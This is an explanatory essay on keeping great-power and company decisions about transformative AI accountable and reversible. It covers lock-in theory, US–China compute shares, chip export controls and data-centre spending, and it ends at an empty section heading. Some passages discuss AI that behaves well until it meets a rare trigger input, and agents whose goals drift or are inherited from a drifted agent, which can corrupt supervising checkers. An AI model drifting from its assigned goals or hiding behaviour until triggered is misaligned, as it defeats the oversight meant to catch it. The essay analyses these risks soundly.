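# Keeping Great-Power Decisions on Transformative AI Accountable and Reversible

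## What makes a decision about AI a long-run decision, and who takes such decisions?

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most decisions in the field are ordinary policy, which a government can amend after seeing how it works. But if AI changes the world economy and the balance of military power as much as many researchers expect, some decisions that the United States, China and a handful of companies make over the next few years could settle who holds power, and under what rules, for generations or much longer. The problem is how to keep these decisions accountable and reversible while their consequences are still unclear.

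### The kinds of AI at issue

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes AI's effect on the world rather than its level of skill, so a collection of fairly narrow systems could qualify.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can, though definitions differ in how capable it must be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, assume a system that performs all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require only that it outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

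Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, which is a much broader sense.)

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would spill over into the rest of science. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research would speed up sharply, perhaps enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments would lag behind, and so would governments. If the last hundred years had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President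 Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Hard-to-reverse decisions would arrive faster than elections, courts or treaty talks usually move.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how an important feature of the world, such as who governs it or which values powerful people hold, will turn out in the long run. The long-run outcome is notably uncertain before the feature is locked in, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterward.

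The uncertainty Finnveden and colleagues have in mind is that of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance. Better forecasting alone therefore locks nothing in, because lock-in requires a change in the world itself.

Suppose such an observer sees four possible world orders for the year 2200, each with a probability of 25%: American dominance, Chinese dominance, a lasting balance among several powers, and a shared world authority. Then one country gains a lead in AI that its rivals cannot close, and the forecast moves to 90% for that country's dominance and about 3.3% for each of the alternatives. The world order is now locked in. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Here it falls from 2 bits to about 0.63,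 which is equivalent to going from four equally likely outcomes to about one and a half.

Few single decisions would lock in a long-run outcome, but a series of them more plausibly could. For example, an export rule might raise one country's odds from 25% to 35%, a military programme might raise them to 50%, and the failure of a treaty might raise them to 70%. None of these steps looks like lock-in, but by the end the outcome is close to settled. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, since they expect there might be no sharp point at which values lock in. It therefore seems better to define a long-run decision as one that appreciably shifts the odds of long-run outcomes, whether or not it settles them.

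The philosopher Toby Ord had offered another definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds a case that the word "impossible" doesn't cover, in which rulers could change their society at any time but never will. A definition based on probability covers this case, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that it puts a rash decision to lock in someone's current best guess in the same class as the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. Anyone who cares about accountability will want to distinguish between the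 two, and probabilities alone are not enough to do so.

Path dependence is a broader concept than lock-in. It means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently, and it can occur without narrowing the distant future. An election decided by a few hundred votes may change ten years of policy without changing the odds for the next century. Forethought treats lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no clear boundary between the two.

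Something can last a long time without having been locked in. Taxation will probably last as long as states do, but it would have done so on almost any course of history, so no event locked it in. A locked-in world can also keep changing. Forethought gives the example of a society stuck in cycles of boom and bust, which changes constantly but only within a narrow range. It also considers whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds a superintelligence that reliably pursues its makers' goals. Even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically, which country won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is.

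Lock-in can be good or bad. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so would be a guarantee of basic human rights that no later government could remove. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently. They see promise in institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. On that view, much of the argument about lock-in is about which exceptions to allow and who chooses them.

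### The countries and companies that decide

According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. The scarce input is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers often measure the compute used for one model in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and a country's total stock in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

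National shares of compute depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from an independent research group, has the newest figures by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all the compute that Chinese developers can use, including chips they rent abroad through the cloud and chips smuggled into China.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
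|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute that companies own, end of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | just over 5% (without smuggled chips) | Epoch AI and Epoch AI |
| Compute within reach, with rented and smuggled chips | no estimate | about an eighth | ChinaTalk |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |

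Estimates of China's AI compute are uncertain. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025; its median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. On any of these estimates, China has far less compute than the United States, and the gap seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts the US share of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, well above its share of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

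Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are similarly concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much compute. Forethought worries that during an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive.

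Money partly explains why so few countries matter. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, according to the think tank Brookings, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters. Epoch AI attributes this largely to the rise of big technology companies, most of them American. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI. The same index notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan matters more than its own share of compute would suggest.

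Private companies own most of this hardware and take many of the decisions, such as what to train, when to release it, whom to sell to, and whether to let anyone download the finished model. How far a government can steer these companies is a separate question. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link alone establishes government control. The United States is in an unusually strong position to steer these companies because it has both the largest owners of compute and most of the machines.

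China's control over its companies is harder to judge from outside. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate state strategy backed by public policy and capital. That judgement comes from a rival country's legislature, and state support does not show that officials in Beijing make the release decisions themselves.

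In the summer of 2026, the US government stopped an AI company's decision, then permitted it on conditions. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an export-control order that applies to a single firm. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. To comply, it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government then allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls about a week later, DW reported. In exchange, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters,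 Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it of any malicious activity.

### Accountability and reversibility

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). Accountability exists where some people have the right to hold a power-holder to a set of standards, to judge whether the power-holder has met them, and to impose sanctions if not. Judging requires information, so for any decision about AI we can ask what standard applies, who can find out what happened, and who can impose a penalty.

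By Anthropic's account, the June order was poorly explained, because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The standard was also unclear. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but its complaint about missing reasons would hold even if the models were dangerous, because a court, a congressional committee or a voter has little to judge without them.

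Grant and Keohane distinguish two kinds of accountability, which differ in who is entitled to impose sanctions. A ruler may be accountable to the people who entrusted them with power or to the people their actions affect. American voters can punish an American administration, but foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 could not. Decisions about AI may affect people almost anywhere.

Grant and Keohane also point out that accountability works after the fact, although the prospect of a penalty may deter a bad decision. This is good enough for most policy, but it fails where nobody can undo the damage, or where the decision has taken power away from the courts or voters who would have imposed the penalty.

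We therefore need a separate test for reversibility, consisting of three questions about any decision: how much money and effort would undoing it take, how long would that take, and who can order it?

Undoing a choice can cost far more than making it, as happened with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing it then took years and billions of dollars, and Congress had to provide the money.

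The test should include who can order a reversal, because cost and speed alone can mislead. A dictator could perhaps end his own rule in a day and at no expense, but if nobody else can order it, the decision is reversible only for him. This is Forethought's case of rulers who could change course but never will.

The June order was easy to undo by comparison. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls by letter within weeks, though customers could not recover the time they had lost. The controls could return just as easily. Thomas and colleagues report that Lutnick, in the same letter, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

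## How could a choice made this century still bind people long afterwards?

The controls on Fable 5 lasted a few weeks. Regimes and constitutions can last for centuries, but a death, a revolt, an invasion or an invention has eventually changed nearly all of them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that withstand all of these for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would build them.

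### From a stored goal to a stable institution

Such an institution would have to keep an exact record of its goal, staff itself with AI systems that go on pursuing that goal, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Writing is a poor way to record a goal because it preserves only the writers' words. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, either a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases. Later generations could ask that mind about a new dilemma and get a fairly clear answer.

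The record need not decay either. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping between one check and the next. If the institution keeps three copies and restores the majority value at each check, the chance of an error drops to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the copies would have to be kept in different places. Otherwise, one earthquake could damage all five.

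Getting AI systems to pursue the goal is harder, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use methods that would be too slow and expensive in a competitive market. And its founders might accept an AI that only mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations who might not share them at all.

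Even a well-aligned AI might change as it learned. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but that program can still develop a different goal as it learns. An AI's values may be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, rather than stored in a separate file that could simply be guarded. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest often resetting systems to a well-tested state, having copies with less experience supervise those with more, and taking majority votes among copies with different histories.

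Testing could miss an AI that behaves well until it sees an input its testers cannot produce. One such input is the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To guard against this, the institution would need to supervise the AI constantly or have a reliable way to read its internal workings. A very cautious institution could go further and ban any philosophy or technology that might destabilize its AI systems.

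For the last step, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would do all the work it depends on, so a strike could not bring it down. They could also watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and another decade at those rates would bring the annual cost to between about $300 and $15,000. The institution might need much less surveillance than this, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

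Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure that AI would keep pursuing those goals. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid most causes of change if it accepted complete stagnation.

### What ended earlier regimes

When authoritarian rulers die, their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, because a dictator who will soon fall to a coup gains little from a longer life, while a party that survives every coup still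 changes when its leader dies. An end to ageing would therefore matter most for regimes that had already dealt with their other threats. Longer lives would also slow the change that democracies undergo as one generation of voters replaces another.

Revolts succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when rebels are strong enough to defeat the forces that stay loyal. Automated forces that always obeyed the regime would not join a revolt or stand aside, and rebels could not defeat a regime that was sufficiently stronger than they were. Both claims assume that the regime has solved the alignment problem and has replaced the people it used to rely on.

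Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost entirely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI alone would not remove this pressure from outside. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to eliminate. Eliminating it would take a world government, a single dominant power, or weapons that give defenders a lasting advantage.

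New technology can also favour new values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruption would end at technological maturity, when society has made every major invention. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could end sooner if one coalition were already so dominant that no invention could let a powerless faction overtake it. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised system would survive might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised one.

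### A constitution that AI enforces

Forethought's essay on path dependence, which the philosopher William MacAskill published in August 2025, turns this argument into a design. Suppose that a single country, alliance or world government dominates the world after AGI and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
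2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the country itself, or every military and police system might obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned) in many places.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the same goal.

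MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Suppose such a constitution, adopted in 2040, bans mass surveillance. In 2090, the AI that enforces it approves a network of brain implants that record whatever their wearers see. Fifty years of experience may have shifted the AI's views, so the government loads its 2040 version, explains what an implant is, and asks whether the network breaks the ban. If the old version says it does, the newer one has probably drifted.

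The old version has to learn about fifty years of change before it can judge, and the way someone summarises those years could steer its answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing many copies differently and presenting the arguments in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, it is unreliable, and the institution could fall back on a safe second-best option. Still, whoever controlled the briefings would have considerable power over what the constitution meant.

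The same mechanisms could protect the exceptions that Finnveden and colleagues favour, such as democratic voting. Revolution might become impossible, but elections would continue, and no particular policy would have to be permanent.

MacAskill thinks two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides would uphold it. That would help with commitment problems, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. A country could even bind itself alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an irrevocable promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. Such a promise deters attackers only because nobody can cancel it, which also makes it dangerous if it turns out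 to be a mistake.

### Long lives, designed successors and lasting borders

Rulers who never died would not need a constitution to preserve their choices. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AI that closely imitated him. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended biological ageing might have part of this effect, although a single long-lived ruler would still depend on other people.

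Values could also outlive the people who hold them. Most minds created after AGI will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose their preferences. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then rule a population designed to approve of the regime, and would not need surveillance. Moral progress could also end without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in a similar way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it could stop that progress unintentionally. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot, for example, might choose never to doubt their religion.

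Concentrating power globally would remove the pressure that rival countries, companies and ideologies now exert on each other. A world dictator might still reconsider or cede power, so the future would not be entirely settled, but they would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill also expects whoever wins a contest for global power to be more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

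A stable balance among several powers could last just as long if defending territory stayed much easier than conquering it. Castles and trench warfare gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. After technological maturity, there might be no new ways left to find, and borders could stay fixed indefinitely. This might be especially true of star systems because they are so far apart. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was strongest when settlement began would keep nearly everything, while an auction by governments would give the star systems to the richest. This problem may not be remote, because MacAskill calculates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. Collecting that much energy would require an enormous industrial expansion.

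### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders could achieve permanent control in stages. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for 10 years. During those years they develop the means to secure it for another 20, and during those 20 they find a way to hold it for 40 more. Each period of control gives them time to secure a longer one, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

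A regime can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough. If its leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that risk halves each time the period doubles, their chance of ruling indefinitely is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and they will eventually fall. These numbers are only illustrative.

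Finnveden and colleagues add that such a regime need not decide in advance what to make permanent. A group could first make society stable in general, then settle on its values over hundreds of years. Some leaders might start doing this only to stay safe. If AGI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, anyone who wanted to keep power for an ordinary lifetime might have to make society far more stable than it is now, and extending that stability might then take little extra effort.

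MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Cutting it by a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from data or a model, and nobody has a way to measure the value of the future.

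### The record of constant change

Technology could plausibly remove several of the causes that have kept human societies changing, such as the mortality of rulers and the disloyalty of soldiers. This is the best reason to doubt that societies will always change, even though their history seems like good evidence that they will. MacAskill instead compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. The analogy shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that anything is slowing change down.

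The philosopher Eric Schliesser's objection is more specific. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book, he points out that Finnveden and colleagues' strongest conclusion is conditional on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution, which comes close to assuming world peace. He also doubts that technology makes values more uniform, since writing, for instance, greatly increased the variety of ideas.

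However, a country might also reach dominance without agreement, through a lead in AI. Or it might lock in its own institutions at home and keep a stable share of world power. These alternatives depend on a decisive lead or a lasting advantage for defenders, neither of which is certain. The argument about values holds even if technology doesn't inherently favour uniformity, provided that a powerful group wants uniformity and has the means to enforce it. This fits well with Schliesser's own observation that the absence of empire helps a variety of values to flourish.

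Karnofsky thinks military competition might continue indefinitely. The outcome could still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working societies would tend to take over. People could therefore be unable to change the future even if nobody controlled it.

### Drifting goals and unreliable machines

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, he adds, and it "consistently rots". This is a good argument against relying on long life alone. But the case for AI-enforced institutions rests on the ability to wake exact copies of the founders and have them inspect their successors, which no city or nation has ever been able to do.

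Experiments on current AI agents bear on whether such inspections would work. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All of the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt under adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent models were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and did not return to the original goal.

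A reset would clear this kind of drift, because it comes from what an agent has just read. The result is more worrying for supervision, since a trusted checker might be corrupted by reading a corrupted system's records. Finnveden and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem and suggested showing checkers less, but that may also make them miss more problems.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that knowledge serves values and cannot be separated from them. If so, no AI could keep its goals isolated from what it learns about a changing world. A regime could respond by learning less, but it would then stagnate. The paper also warns that AI systems selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones. AI values might therefore drift from what the founders planned without anyone else gaining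 a say.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute the idea that AI would carry out a leader's wishes faithfully. They explain that training a statistical model to perform well on average makes it less accurate in rare situations, often with no warning that its output is unreliable. They also argue that even loyal officials can frustrate their leaders, because they have to meet several demands that can't be compared on a common scale. Replacing the officials with AI would leave those demands in place. In Maoist China, the central authorities took grain based on exaggerated provincial harvest statistics, and more than 30 million people starved. Models trained to avoid facts that embarrass a regime could create similar blind spots.

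A constitution meant to last for centuries would have to handle rare and novel situations, so Farrell and Shalizi make a strong case against perfect enforcement over very long periods. Their case is weaker against a regime that only needs to keep its opponents out, since many regimes have lasted a long time with officials who were neither loyal nor competent.

### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate processes, each with limits on how fast it can go. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and expect people and organisations to stay in control. On this view, no state will soon give AI control of its army and courts.

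Their position has since shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research) seriously enough to test for it, though they still expect human institutions to set the pace of social change. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected frontier agents' papers on open-ended research questions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that laboratories were close to automating their research cycle, although humans were still involved.

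MacAskill is also uncertain that the transition will be fast. In a forum post that summarises the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. Most lock-in mechanisms would also work after a slow transition. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the world they describe, so their view does not rule out lock-in later in the century. However, slow diffusion makes it less likely that one country will suddenly gain a decisive lead, and it would give courts, voters and rival states more time to respond.

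### Doubts about long-run influence

Some sceptics think the effects of nearly everything people do now will fade over long periods, with human extinction the only exception. MacAskill argues that extinction is less exceptional than it seems, because if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Someone who works to prevent extinction is therefore already betting that a human civilisation would be better than its replacement. Fear of an AI takeover involves a similar bet, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. A sceptic can consistently reject all such comparisons, but it is hard to accept these two and still refuse to compare a world under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance.

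Everyone who reflects for long enough might reach similar moral conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that early choices would then matter much less, except under institutions that refused to reflect.

The case for stability over millions of years depends mostly on two premises. The first is that someone can keep AI systems loyal to a fixed goal, or restore them when they stray. The second is that no outside rival is strong enough to overturn the result. If either is false, the case largely fails. Binding people for a century or two requires much less, because even imperfect AI could keep a regime in power that long. Karnofsky also argues that even without any lock-in, this century could be the last chance to shape the handover from a world that humans run to one that they don't.

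MacAskill's book favours institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries and give humanity time to reflect. Hanson's most practical objection is that a central power able to do that could itself produce the permanent dominance it was meant to prevent.

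## Which decisions are the leading powers taking now, and how hard is each to undo?

The leading powers are now making decisions about chips, data centres, safety rules and government software. No government is yet training an AI to enforce a permanent constitution, and the officials responsible could cancel most of the current decisions quickly. But cancelling a decision doesn't always undo its effects. A decision is *formally* reversible if someone has the legal power to cancel it. It is *practically* reversible if cancelling it would also restore, at a bearable cost, roughly the choices people had before. Cancelling a decision and undoing its effects may differ in cost, in time and in who can order them.

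### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within earlier limits. The administration reversed the halt within three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications for it one by one.

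Washington's approval of sales to ten Chinese companies did not restore the trade. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was now the obstacle. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

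By November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 but then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Either the US or the Chinese government can stop this trade alone, but restarting it requires approval from both and a company willing to sell.

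Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of China's market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

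Lifting a control would not reverse this shift. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they buy Huawei's and pay engineers to adapt their software. The sales help Huawei develop better chips, and Beijing then has a larger domestic industry to protect. Even if Nvidia returns with a better product, its customers have to worry that Washington might cut them off again. Every American reversal, even one that loosens controls, gives them another reason to worry.

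It is less clear how much of the shift the controls caused. Huang had a commercial interest in blaming them, and China had been trying to make more of its own chips since well before 2022. Its chipmakers would probably have gained ground anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The controls may also have done what their supporters wanted, since China still has far less compute than the United States. Chinese chips now hold more than half of the home market, but Nvidia still leads in training frontier models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The controls did little lasting harm if China was always going to replace Nvidia, but if it would have stayed dependent, they gave up a source of American influence that no later president can restore just by lifting them.

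### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS filed a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even when only the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese.

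The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so Chinese customers could use roughly 760 of them in one data centre, or across several linked data centres, before the rule applied. That is enough computing power for many businesses but far too little to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

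BIS put the rule into force as an interim final rule before asking for comments, and it could withdraw the rule just as quickly. It will accept comments until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the office that would formally revoke it may not be the one that decides whether to do so.

The practical effects will grow with time. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until about February 17, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. If BIS reversed the decision in December, most of those customers could stay. If it waited a few years, they would probably have moved to data centres with Chinese chips, and some host countries might have started buying those chips too.

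The November rule also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it stayed formally in place for the next 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts applied. Reversing a decision by announcement is fast, but it can leave those who must comply without a clear rule.

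### The data-centre build-out

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some spending unrelated to AI.

Much of this spending is still only promised, and a company can back out by paying a penalty or finding someone to take over a lease. Once it has spent the money on a building, it can only sell the building or use it for something else. Company boards make these decisions, although governments influence them. In July 2025, for instance, Trump signed an order to fast-track AI data centres, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but that would not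 remove data centres that had already been built.

The machines inside them do not last as long. Suppose a company's chips are evenly spread in age and each is useful for five years. If it stopped buying replacements, it would lose a fifth of its original stock each year and have 40% left after three years. The amount of compute is therefore fairly easy to reduce, at least for an owner willing to accept the loss. Buildings, power lines and grid connections can last for decades, so the compute's location is much harder to change.

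The location of data centres matters because a government can inspect, tax or seize machines on its own territory. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent a concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. This is much easier while companies are still choosing sites. Once they have built, their lenders, their suppliers and the towns that tax them will have reasons to oppose a move.

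### The White House Accord

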